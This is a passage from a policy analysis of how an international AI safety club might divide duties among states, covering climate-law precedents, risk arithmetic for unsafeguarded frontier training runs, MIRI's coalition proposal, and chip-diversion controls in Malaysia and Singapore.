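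Published research also persists and helps later developers build more capable models. But it helps safety researchers too, and counting it against the states that shared it would give them a reason to keep research secret. A club should probably leave published research out when calculating states' responsibilities.

A better version of the premise for AI is that whoever creates a risk now should do more to control it. This has some support in existing law. The customary duty to prevent environmental harm arises when there is a risk of significant harm, before any harm has happened. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines, the International Court of Justice also held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Neither duty depends on a state's past record, and the second could matter to a host state that knows what its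 tenant is doing. It is unclear whether a court would apply either duty to a dangerous training run.

Climate law relies less on states' contribution to the problem when it sets duties for the future. Rajamani notes that the court named past and current emissions as a basis for CBDR but left them out when it explained due diligence, where it mainly discussed capabilities. She calls the omission telling. Including emissions would have raised awkward questions, such as whether the same test should apply to pollution between two neighbours or only to damage to the whole planet. The court also declined to treat "the polluter pays" as a rule that applies between states without a treaty. If a club wants developer states to pay for accidents, its members will have to agree to that in writing.

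Deciding whose contribution counts is also hard. The court's inquiry covered both the production and the consumption that lead to emissions, and most states that answered a judge's question on the subject thought that fossil fuel producers have duties as well as users. A Norwegian hospital's payments for the current frontier model seem too weak a link to the next one to justify making Norway supervise training. The hospital arguably contributes to the next model, as a fuel user contributes to emissions, but it has no say in how the developer tests it. A state whose residents use a model to attack a power grid contributes to harm far more directly, even if nobody there trains models.

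### Who can do something about it

In climate policy, richer states are mostly better able to act. A rich country can close its coal plants and pay for cleaner power. With frontier AI, wealth is often a poor guide to whether a state can prevent an accident, because that depends on who has authority over the developer, the weights and the data centre.

Norway is rich and could hire excellent model evaluators, but it cannot order a Californian company to show them an unreleased model. Malaysia is poorer, yet it can inspect the data centres on its territory, and the US government can stop a release. If each state must use the means it has, the three would have quite different obligations, and their incomes would not explain the differences.

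So the second premise still holds, provided that the club separates the duty to act from the duty to pay. States with legal power over a developer or a data centre should use it, and wealthy states should help pay even if they have nothing to supervise on their own territory. For example, Norway could fund inspectors for Malaysia.

The climate convention already separates, to some extent, the duty to limit emissions from the duty to pay for other countries. Annex I countries must limit their own emissions, but only those also listed in Annex II must provide money and help developing countries adapt to climate change.

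A host state with a huge data centre and a tiny regulator can also use its limited capacity as an excuse. Due diligence requires less of it because it has little capacity, but more because a frontier run could do great harm. The court listed both factors but gave no formula for weighing them, and the host and its neighbours would surely weigh them differently. In the climate context, two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, warned in a joint declaration, which Rajamani quotes, that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

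The court's distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result offers a solution. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make its best efforts, while an obligation of result requires it to achieve a specific outcome. The emission inventories in Article 4(1) are obligations of result, and they bind poor countries as well as rich ones. The court added that a state cannot meet an obligation of result by adopting a policy as a mere formality, and that the policy must be able to achieve its goal.

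An AI club could follow this pattern. "A host shall ensure that qualified inspectors check a data centre before a frontier run begins" would be an obligation of result. A state with too few inspectors could borrow some from the club, charge the tenant for them or refuse the run. "A host shall make every effort to detect undeclared runs" would be an obligation of conduct, because no state can promise to detect all of them. A poor state could then be required to do less than a rich one to detect undeclared runs, but it could not let a declared run go ahead without an inspection.

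This also avoids a bad incentive. If a state's duties grew with its regulator's skill, a government that wanted to attract foreign developers would have a reason to keep the regulator weak.

Refusing a training run takes very little administrative capacity, but the state loses rent, jobs and perhaps a share of a new industry. That loss will hurt a poor state more than a rich one, so the third premise applies here.

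### Room to develop

According to the preamble to the climate convention, developing countries' share of emissions will grow "to meet their social and development needs". This reasoning depends on the fact that in 1992 a country could hardly build power stations, roads and housing without burning more fuel, so a strict limit on emissions would have limited construction too. Developing countries have also distinguished between the emissions people produce to survive and the luxury emissions of the rich.

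The closest thing to a survival need in AI is the need to use it. A health ministry may want a model that reads X-rays where there are too few radiologists, and a farm service may want one that answers questions in a local language. Such needs give a state a strong claim to the club's benefits. A deployer state that meets its few duties should not have to fear that another member will cut off its hospitals' access to AI.

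The gap in access to computing power is large. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that countries of the Global North have 75 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, while the whole of Africa has less than 1 per cent. It also reports that, relative to income per head, AI processors often cost African countries 10 to 30 times more than they cost developed countries. These figures support giving poorer countries money, training and shared computing capacity, but they don't show that any country needs an exemption from safety testing.

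A government could reasonably argue that the premise covers training too. A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them if a foreign government changes its mind, and a country that trains its own also gets skilled jobs. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves want all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, not only to use it.

That supports a right to train models under the same rules as everyone else, but a right to train them without supervision needs a further argument. The comparison with emissions doesn't provide one, because power stations produced emissions whether a country wanted them or not, while a developer can train a model without skipping safety tests and skips them to save money or time.

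Independent testing would probably cost little compared with the chips for a frontier run. The 32,000 older chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would cost $800 million at an assumed $25,000 each, excluding buildings and electricity. If testing cost $20 million, that would be 2.5 per cent of the price of the chips, so a project that could afford the chips could afford the test. A foreign tenant paying for the run could pay for the test too, even if the host state were poor.

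Latecomers have a stronger complaint about delay. If the only approved evaluators worked in Washington and London, a new developer in India might wait months for an appointment while its American competitors went ahead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that developed countries often lead in setting standards and so raise costs for countries that come later. A club could easily do the same, since established companies know the tests and may have helped write them. It should give latecomers votes on the standards, approve evaluators in several regions and set a deadline for each test. Latecomers could then compete without releasing untested models.

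Most developers in poorer countries would not need even that, because they work far below any frontier threshold. For example, a university that fine-tunes a small model for Swahili speakers would have no obligations to the club under an activity-based rule.

Poor states may also want strict rules for everyone, because they often have fewer people to repair a hospital network after an attack and less money to replace what the attack destroys. Rajamani explains that in climate law, a country's vulnerability depends partly on its capacity to cope. The court did not expressly make vulnerability a basis for unequal duties, but vulnerability can still shape a country's interests. In the campaign for the 2025 opinion, Vanuatu wanted room to develop, but also firmer obligations for large emitters, including those among the developing countries. A small deployer state could take the same view of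 an unsupervised training run in a larger developing country.

### China and Norway under each division

A club that copied the climate convention would sort its members by income, or at least by a list that originally roughly tracked income. Every member would count its large models and report serious incidents. Only members listed as developed countries would have to require safety cases and independent evaluation and give an authority the power to stop a training run. They would also pay most of the costs.

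A club that sorted members by role would first look at what happens on each member's territory or under the control of its companies. The table compares the results.

| State | Duties under the climate convention's division | Duties under a division by role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Counting and reporting | Full duties of a developer and a host |
| Norway | Full duties, with no frontier developer to apply them to, and payments to others | Duties of a deployer, and of a host if its data centres pass the threshold |
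| United States | Full duties, and payments to others | Full duties of a developer and a host |
| United Arab Emirates | Counting and reporting | Duties of a host, and of a developer if the training threshold is low enough |
| Kenya | Counting and reporting | Duties of a deployer |

The two divisions give much the same duties for the United States and Kenya, but almost opposite duties for China and Norway. Norway would have to prepare for frontier models even though nobody there trains them. China would have to report its models but would not have to supervise their developers.

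The first mistake wastes some Norwegian money, but the second is worse because it leaves one of the two largest centres of AI development without the main safety duties. The second mistake would also make the club hard to form, since no US government is likely to accept outside evaluation of American companies while their Chinese competitors only file reports.

The lighter offer still has some merit. China might refuse the full duties but agree to report, and reliable reports about Chinese models would be useful. In climate policy, emissions inventories gave governments shared figures to argue about before all of them had accepted limits. But a club offers benefits in return for following safety rules. If China got chips and market access for reports alone, the other members would have little left to offer in return for further commitments.

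An old list of developing countries can be a poor fit for AI. The United Arab Emirates is on the developing side under the climate convention, yet it is building the vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The court's opinion would help a little, since it allows a state's status to change with its circumstances. But income usually changes over decades, while a new data centre can make a state a host in a day, so even an income test that was kept up to date would lag behind.

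A club could still use income to set each state's financial contribution while setting its safety duties by role, so that Norway would pay more than Kenya even if both were deployers. China would then have a developer's duties but could argue for a smaller contribution than the United States because its income per head is lower. A smaller contribution would benefit China as a developing country without weakening the supervision of its models.

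### The World Internet Conference paper

The paper by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most direct attempt to apply CBDR to AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for a committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent, Chinese state bodies and several foreign universities. The paper is dated November 2025 and appeared as a preprint a year later. It is a proposal and does not commit the Chinese government.

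Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a global framework under the United Nations, with duties that vary by a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which presumably means its laws and regulators. They cite CBDR and the special treatment of developing countries in world trade law as models. They complain that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence on the rules.

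Participation figures support the complaint about influence. Of the 193 UN members, seven took part in all of seven prominent initiatives on AI governance, and 118 took part in none. The figures are weaker evidence about burdens, because a country that joined none of the initiatives has no say in them but has also made no commitments under them.

Elsewhere in the paper, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a risk for the whole world. They call this the "barrel effect", because a wooden barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, however tall the others are.

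If that is right, can some countries have lighter duties? It depends on which of the three criteria makes them lighter.

Technological capacity is the least problematic reason for differentiating obligations. A country with no large data centres and no frontier developers can have few active duties without leaving a gap, at least until its situation changes. Dividing duties by capacity is therefore close to dividing them by role. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want "technologically leading developers" to answer for the risks of frontier models. They don't make clear whether they mean companies or countries, but either way the heavier duties would cover the work of Chinese frontier companies.

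A country's level of development is a weaker reason for varying AI obligations. Lower income could justify cheaper membership and more help, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a model. A poor country can host a powerful data centre that a foreign company paid for, and an accident there would be as dangerous as one in a rich country.

Governance foundation is the basis for differentiating duties that is hardest to reconcile with the barrel effect. A country with a weak regulator would get lighter duties because of that weakness, even though the weakness is itself the gap. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could look for such a country.

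Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that lighter duties would be temporary. They propose long-term help with staff, laws and technical standards, which should strengthen the least capable states over time. But a developer with enough chips can finish a frontier training run in two months, while building a competent regulator takes years. The help would have to include outside inspectors to do the work in the meantime.

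This becomes more urgent under their finance proposal, in which public and private investors would jointly pay for computing centres in developing countries, partly through special funds and bonds. If the plan worked, some countries with new and untested regulators would become host states. It may well be worth doing, given how little computing capacity Africa has. Lenders could make inspection a condition of the loan, which would let the country develop without leaving a gap in oversight.

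The two claims are compatible if differentiation decides who pays, who gets help and which duties are active. They conflict if it lets one country supervise a frontier training run less strictly than another would. The paper has passages that support each reading, but its proposals are too general to show which is intended.

They do give countries without frontier developers something besides lighter duties, because they think the parties affected by a model should have an effective right to supervise its makers. In a club, this could give Kenya a vote on evaluation standards, or the right to ask for a second test of a model that its ministries use. A deployer might value this more than an exemption from duties that would never have applied to it.

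Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would probably reject the club itself. They criticise export controls and the "small cliques" of countries that write exclusive rules, and a club that withholds chips from outsiders would involve both. Their objection has some force because, under the barrel effect, the country with the weakest safety limits everyone's safety, and that country may be outside the club. But they acknowledge that global negotiations usually take years while AI can change in months. A club could start sooner and admit other countries later, though it would need to offer terms they might accept.

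### What governments have asked for

Governments' public positions are less clear than the climate comparison might suggest. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, summarising several official documents, report that in 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for inclusive, fair and sustainable international AI governance. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and India, asked for cooperation on infrastructure, skills and investment. China's own initiatives combine development with safety, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

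In these three summaries, governments ask for access, investment and a larger voice, but not for weaker safety tests on frontier models. The same governments have defended CBDR in climate talks, but that doesn't make the summaries evidence of support for weaker tests. The summaries aren't evidence of opposition either, since general calls for fairness are compatible with both positions.

The Call for Control of September 2026 is slight evidence for the other side, since developing countries signed its request for mandatory testing before deployment, which made no exception for them. But signing a declaration commits a government to very little, and one that accepts equal terms in a political text may still ask for an exemption, a grace period or money once those terms become law.

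Climate diplomacy suggests that China would be among the states asking for lighter obligations. China and India resisted the idea that the Paris Agreement had changed the old categories, and large developing-country emitters were especially reluctant to give up the protection of the 1992 list. China would have a similar interest in an AI club that based obligations on income. But it would also have an interest in strict rules for American developers, and it could hardly get those without accepting comparable rules for its own.

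Countries that train no frontier models may have less to disagree about. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, technologically advanced countries worry more about competition and security, while developing countries care more about access, skills and local uses. A deployer state could therefore accept the same safety rules as everyone else, most of which would not yet apply to it, in return for a supply of AI that other members could not cut off at will. It should ask for substantial benefits, because it would be giving up the freedom to host an unsupervised frontier training run later.

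## When exempting a state is safe

A simpler bargain would ask nothing of a state that trains no frontier models and hosts no large data centres. The state would keep its freedom, and the club would have one fewer negotiation to finish. Whether the other members could safely accept this depends on how states' efforts combine.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally taken the amount of such a good to be the sum of what everyone contributes, and he studied two other rules. If xᵢ is the contribution of state i and X is the amount everyone ends up with, the three rules are:

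- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(xᵢ)
- Best shot: X = max(xᵢ)

If three states contribute 2, 5 and 9, the good they produce is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule, which counts only the smallest contribution, and 9 under the best-shot rule, which counts only the largest. If the club exempts the smallest contributor and it stops contributing, the good falls by an eighth to 14 under the sum rule, falls to 0 under the weakest-link rule, and stays at 9 under the best-shot rule.

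The economist Scott Barrett gives examples of each in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, wherever they happen. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that still has the disease can spoil the whole effort, so an eradication campaign cannot exempt any country. Polio vaccines were a best shot, since researchers in the United States developed them for Americans and the whole world now uses them. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, names Monaco as a country whose emissions are too small to matter much. A climate treaty can therefore exempt Monaco.

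Even a weakest-link good doesn't require every state to pay its own way. According to Barrett, the poor countries where smallpox persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home, but some could not have done it without help. Outside help came to about $100 million, and eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. When a weak state's failure would undo everyone's work, other states are better off paying for its share than exempting it.

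Hirshleifer also found that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. A state that shirks on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, whereas under the best-shot rule each state can hope that another will provide the good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments.

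This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because a state must also trust the others to do their part. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, because no country can count on the rest to stop an attack. A small state worried about AI might likewise protect its own hospital networks without regulating the local data centre.

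### Which rule fits frontier AI

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds all three kinds of good within AI safety. It classes shared standards for safety assessment as a joint effort that needs broad participation, basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link good, and advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) as a best-shot good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues for a joint international research project on the grounds that safety is a public good that states may underfund.

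A club can exempt most states from best-shot research with almost no loss of safety. A breakthrough in one laboratory would help Kenya even if Kenya had no laboratory of its own, although Kenya could still help pay for the research.

The weakest-link view is the one that counts against exempting states, and people who agree on little else hold it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its premise, in its *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds such a system with present methods. A May 2026 commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times gave much the same warning as the World Internet Conference paper's "barrel effect". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the idea to companies, arguing that one firm's strong security protects little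 if its competitors deploy systems that criminals can exploit.

A club can still exempt some states. "Anyone, anywhere" refers to a place where somebody builds the system, and a country with no AI regulator and no AI chips is not yet one. Blomquist and colleagues want basic safety capabilities in every jurisdiction where AI is developed or deployed, which by now must be nearly all of them. But they also write that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. To reconcile these claims, a club has to separate how likely a dangerous run is in a given state from how dangerous the run would be.

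### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Call a frontier training run unsafeguarded if nobody has checked it against the club's rules. Let qᵢ be the chance that such a run takes place in state i in a given year, and hᵢ the chance that the run, if it takes place, causes a catastrophe. The chance that state i is the source of a catastrophe that year is then qᵢhᵢ, and the chance that it is not is 1 − qᵢhᵢ. If the states are independent of one another, multiplying these last terms gives the chance that every state gets through the year safely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

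P = 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢhᵢ)

The following numbers are invented and only show how the formula behaves. Twenty states are exempt from every duty. In each, q is 0.05 and h is 0.02, so each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Together they give

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2.0%

Over ten years that comes to about 18 per cent. If the club adds a few controls, such as tracking chips and requiring hosts to report large jobs, and these cut q to 0.005, the yearly chance falls to about 0.2 per cent and the ten-year chance to about 2 per cent. Across all twenty states, the expected number of unsafeguarded runs falls from one a year to one every ten years.

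While the individual risks are this small, P is almost exactly the sum of the terms qᵢhᵢ. Frontier risk then resembles emissions more than polio, and a state whose q is close to zero adds almost nothing to the total, as Monaco does with emissions. But Monaco is too small ever to emit as much as China, whereas a small state can host as dangerous a run as a large one. One foreign tenant with enough chips could raise a small state's q from almost zero to almost one.

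### How little a full regulator would add

Full duties would require each of the twenty states to set up an authority that can judge safety cases. Such an authority works mainly on h, by making a run safer once somebody proposes it. If it lowers h by some amount Δ, the state's risk falls by about

q × Δ

and if q is zero, so is the benefit. Suppose that a good regulator halves h from 0.02 to 0.01. In a state where the controls have already cut q to 0.005, it removes 0.005 percentage points of yearly risk. In a developer state where an unsafeguarded run would otherwise be certain every year, the same regulator removes a full percentage point, or 200 times as much. A club with a limited number of good evaluators should send nearly all of them to the developer state.

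In the example, exempting a state completely adds ten times as much risk as exempting it with a few controls. That is a strong argument for the controls, but it doesn't support requiring a safety-case regulator in every state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar general position that coordination doesn't require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

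People who disagree about h will disagree about how strict the controls must be. Someone who shares MIRI's view might put h close to 1 for a run that produces a superhuman system. If q were 0.005 in each of twenty states, the yearly chance would be about 9.5 per cent, which nobody should accept. This person would ask for controls that push q much lower. They would be unlikely to ask for twenty safety-case regulators, since on MIRI's view no developer could yet make an adequate case.

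The formula counts only training runs, but people can do harm with a finished model even in a state where q is zero. Exempting a state from the duties on training therefore doesn't settle what duties it should have on use.

### Displacement

The example treats q as a fixed property of each state, but an exemption can change it through displacement, the movement of an activity from a strictly regulated state to a lightly regulated one because their rules differ. Barrett describes the same effect in pollution control, where it is called trade leakage. When some countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise, production shifts to countries that have not acted, and emissions there go up. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for AI developers moving to states with lighter rules.

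A developer gains by moving a run abroad if

S + D > M + L

where S is the cost of the safety tests it avoids, D the cost of the delay it avoids, M the cost of moving and L the expected loss from penalties and lost customers. Take the earlier example of a run on $800 million of chips with a $20 million test. If chips lose their value evenly over three years, each idle month costs about $22 million, so a three-month wait for an evaluator costs about $67 million. The developer would save $87 million by avoiding both, most of it by avoiding the wait. A club could therefore weaken the incentive to move a good deal just by testing faster.

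If the developer only rents a foreign data centre, M may be small and the club has to rely on L. A company that sells to customers in member states would probably lose far more than $87 million if the club shut it out, so it has good reason to stay. A developer with no such customers, or one that thinks nobody will find out, expects to lose little.

Displacement can undo the controls almost completely. Keep q at 0.005 in nineteen of the twenty states, and let the last one attract an unsafeguarded run every year. The total becomes

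P = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.0001)¹⁹ ≈ 2.2%

which is slightly worse than having no controls in any of the twenty states and no displacement. Part of this is not new risk, because the run would otherwise have happened somewhere else. But if supervision at home would have held h to 0.002, the move still adds 1.8 percentage points.

So the risks add up like emissions as long as runs stay where they are, but come closer to a weakest-link problem once developers can choose the most lenient state. Economists call the cases in between "weaker link" problems, in which the lowest contributions matter most but others also count. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the weakest link as the extreme case of this class.

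The club must therefore estimate q as the chance of a run once everyone knows about the exemption. A state with no history of frontier training may look safe to exempt, but the exemption itself could attract training there.

### Whether the risks are independent

Independence looks like the formula's weakest assumption. Developers in different countries read the same papers and buy the same chips, so one flawed method could fail everywhere. Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the safety of different actors' systems can be correlated even if the actors do not coordinate.

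Correlation of this sort matters less than one might expect. Whatever the connections between the twenty states, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 20 × 0.001, or 2.0 per cent. If all the dangerous runs happened and failed together, it would be only 0.1 per cent, because the catastrophes would all fall in the same years. For a given q and h in each state, assuming independence slightly understates the worst case and can badly overstate the best one. (Twenty simultaneous catastrophes might well be worse than one, but the formula doesn't measure that.)

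The more serious problem is that a run in one state can change q or h in another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their measured appetite for risk didn't significantly predict their later unsafe choices after controlling for their position in the race and the players' earlier interactions. A game is limited evidence of how governments or large companies would decide, but the result fits a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In that model, two firms race under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace.

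In the invented example, an exempt state with q at 0.05 adds 0.1 percentage points directly. Suppose that each time the state hosts a run, a competitor in a developer state takes fewer precautions, which raises the competitor's h by 0.01. That adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percentage points. If five competitors react this way, the indirect effect is two and a half times the direct one. Reports from exempt states would help even if they never stopped a run, because developers elsewhere could see that nobody there was overtaking them.

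### Large runs and scarce chips

The example also gives every run the same h, although a small run is probably less dangerous than one at the frontier. If the exempt states could host only runs with an h of 0.002, their combined risk would be 0.2 per cent a year even with q at 0.05. Keeping runs small would then reduce the risk as much as making them ten times rarer. If most of the danger comes from the few largest runs, the club can exempt many states, as long as none of them can host such a run.

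A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 chips. If fewer than that are outside supervision, the twenty states together cannot host even one such run, whatever their laws allow. With 10,000 chips, a developer could do the same work in about 290 days, but few would want to finish a frontier model that late.

Nobody knows how many chips would escape supervision. In a post about secret projects, MIRI estimates between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, even with a demanding inspection system in participating countries. (An H100 is roughly the older chip in these examples.) The low figure is less than a third of what a 90-day run needs, and the high figure is enough for about fifteen runs at once. Depending on where the true number falls, the case for relying on scarce chips could be very good or quite poor. However, chips scattered among many owners would be much less useful than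 the total suggests, and they wear out.

The number of chips that a training run requires will also fall. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then five years from now 1,000 chips could do what takes 32,000 today. An exemption that relies on chips being scarce should therefore have an expiry date, or a threshold that the club can lower quickly.

### MIRI's case for an incomplete coalition

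*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for MIRI that would stop frontier development. MIRI argues in a separate post that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is its reply to the objection that countries outside the treaty would carry on.

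According to this argument, a state outside the coalition would struggle to get the computing power it needed. It could not easily buy chips, because the coalition would include the few countries that make them and the machines used to produce them. Nor could it easily make its own, because the supply chain is too complex to copy quickly. Renting would fail too, because the coalition would check what its own data centres were computing. The outsider's existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to help it, but would offer it supervised computing power for safe uses if it joined. If it persisted, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that also works by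 denying the best chips to states outside it.

If this holds for hostile outsiders, it should hold more easily for a friendly club member that only deploys AI and does not want to train it. But the argument covers only countries with few chips. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and it treats the United States and China as necessary members. Neither government had signed even the non-binding declarations of autumn 2026. A coalition without them would need some other means of pressure, and a proposal for middle powers that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong would use trade restrictions to press other countries into joining.

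MIRI lists many of the objections itself:

- A single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's caution.
- Researchers could move to non-member countries, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful would matter.
- Members could secretly send forbidden research abroad.
- Companies outside would avoid the costs of compliance and undercut those inside, which would then lobby against membership.
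- Somebody has to pay for watching the outsiders, and small countries may be reluctant to share that bill.

Progress in algorithms may be the most damaging objection. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so chip controls alone would block only about a third of such work. MIRI replies that many ideas still need a large test before anyone can rely on them, and that inspectors could spot unapproved methods in large runs on monitored chips. It admits that it does not yet have a good definition of the research it would restrict, and that widely available AI systems that can do AI research would hurt many of its plans.

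One reader of that post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up leftover chips and hiring researchers. MIRI answered that governments would treat the problem like the spread of weapons of mass destruction, by cracking down on smuggling and recruitment. That response requires police who can act where the cartel operates. A state with harmless intentions can still have a high q because it doesn't control its own territory, so a club should not exempt a state merely because the club trusts its government.

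The cost of monitoring is a reason to give states light duties as members rather than leave them outside the club with none. Inspectors have to watch an outsider by satellite and through intelligence, while a member can agree to report its large data centres and let inspectors in.

Exemptions are also riskier in a safety club than in MIRI's coalition. The coalition would deny chips to outsiders so that it could safely ignore them, whereas a club attracts members by supplying chips. An exempt member could therefore get chips without taking on any duties, which would be worse for everyone else than leaving it outside. If the club wants to exempt a state from inspection, it has to keep that state's chip supply well below what a frontier training run needs, and start inspecting before it ships more.

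## Controls on chip diversion

Limiting a state's chip supply works only if the chips stay where the exporter sent them, and many have not. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be enough for about twenty simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each, although the chips are spread among many buyers.

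A duty to prevent chip diversion is one of two light conditions a club might set for states that train no frontier models. The other covers offshore training runs, which don't require moving any chips. Preventing diversion is mostly ordinary trade administration, and the workload depends on how many chips pass through the state.

### Following a shipment

Suppose a cloud company in a host state orders 10,000 chips from a US supplier. The controls would work roughly as follows.

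| Step | Who carries it out | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporting state | Approving the buyer, the place and the use, and telling the importing state |
| End-user check | The chip maker and the server seller | Confirming that the buyer has a data centre for the chips and is not buying for somebody else |
| Import record | Customs in the importing state | Logging the type, quantity and serial numbers |
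| Register of large holdings | The owner of the chips and the data-centre owner report, and the trade ministry keeps the register | Recording where the chips are, and any sale, move or scrapping |
| Re-export or transit permit | The trade ministry decides, and customs stops goods without a permit | Checking the next buyer in the same way as the first |
| Inspection | The trade ministry, with help from the chip maker | Comparing chips on site with the register |
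| Penalties | Courts in the importing state, and the exporting state | Fines and prison, or an end to further supplies |

The records are useful mainly because officials can compare them:

unaccounted for = imported − found on site − legally re-exported − scrapped

Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites can reveal a gap, as it did for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspection found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, a difference of about 50,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. Such a gap is a reason to send inspectors but doesn't prove smuggling, because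 the count may have missed chips in a warehouse or at another site.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, checking a random sample of 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A small team could check that many in a day or two, even at a site with 10,000 chips. Chips in transit are harder to check, since customs officers may have only the shipping papers and a few hours before the goods leave again.

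### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). On 14 July, his ministry announced that exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips would need a permit from that day (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025).

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the ministry used a catch-all clause in an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The clause lets it control unlisted goods that somebody knows or suspects may help to spread weapons of mass destruction. The directive covers the chips and computers that contain them. Under the procedure described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, an exporter who knows or believes that the chips may go to a restricted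 use must notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days in advance.

Malaysia therefore controls chip exports but does not license imports. Data centres also do not have to disclose their end users (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). Without a register, officials have little to check export permits against.

In November 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, came under suspicion of sending chips on to China. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centres and brings its own servers, so a chip register that relied on data-centre owners might miss its chips. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law would let him investigate it. A day later his ministry said it had never cleared the company and was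 checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The ministry announced no finding of wrongdoing.

Malaysia does not appear to have prosecuted anyone under the permit rule by the end of that month. It promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve firms that Washington had just blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government is also considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of processors they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This would in effect create a register of new sites, but the ministry would still have to find out what the existing ones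 contain.

### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore has gone further in court, mostly under fraud law. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025, managers of a group of companies called Aperia told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia. The authorities have said it is unclear whether the servers stayed there.

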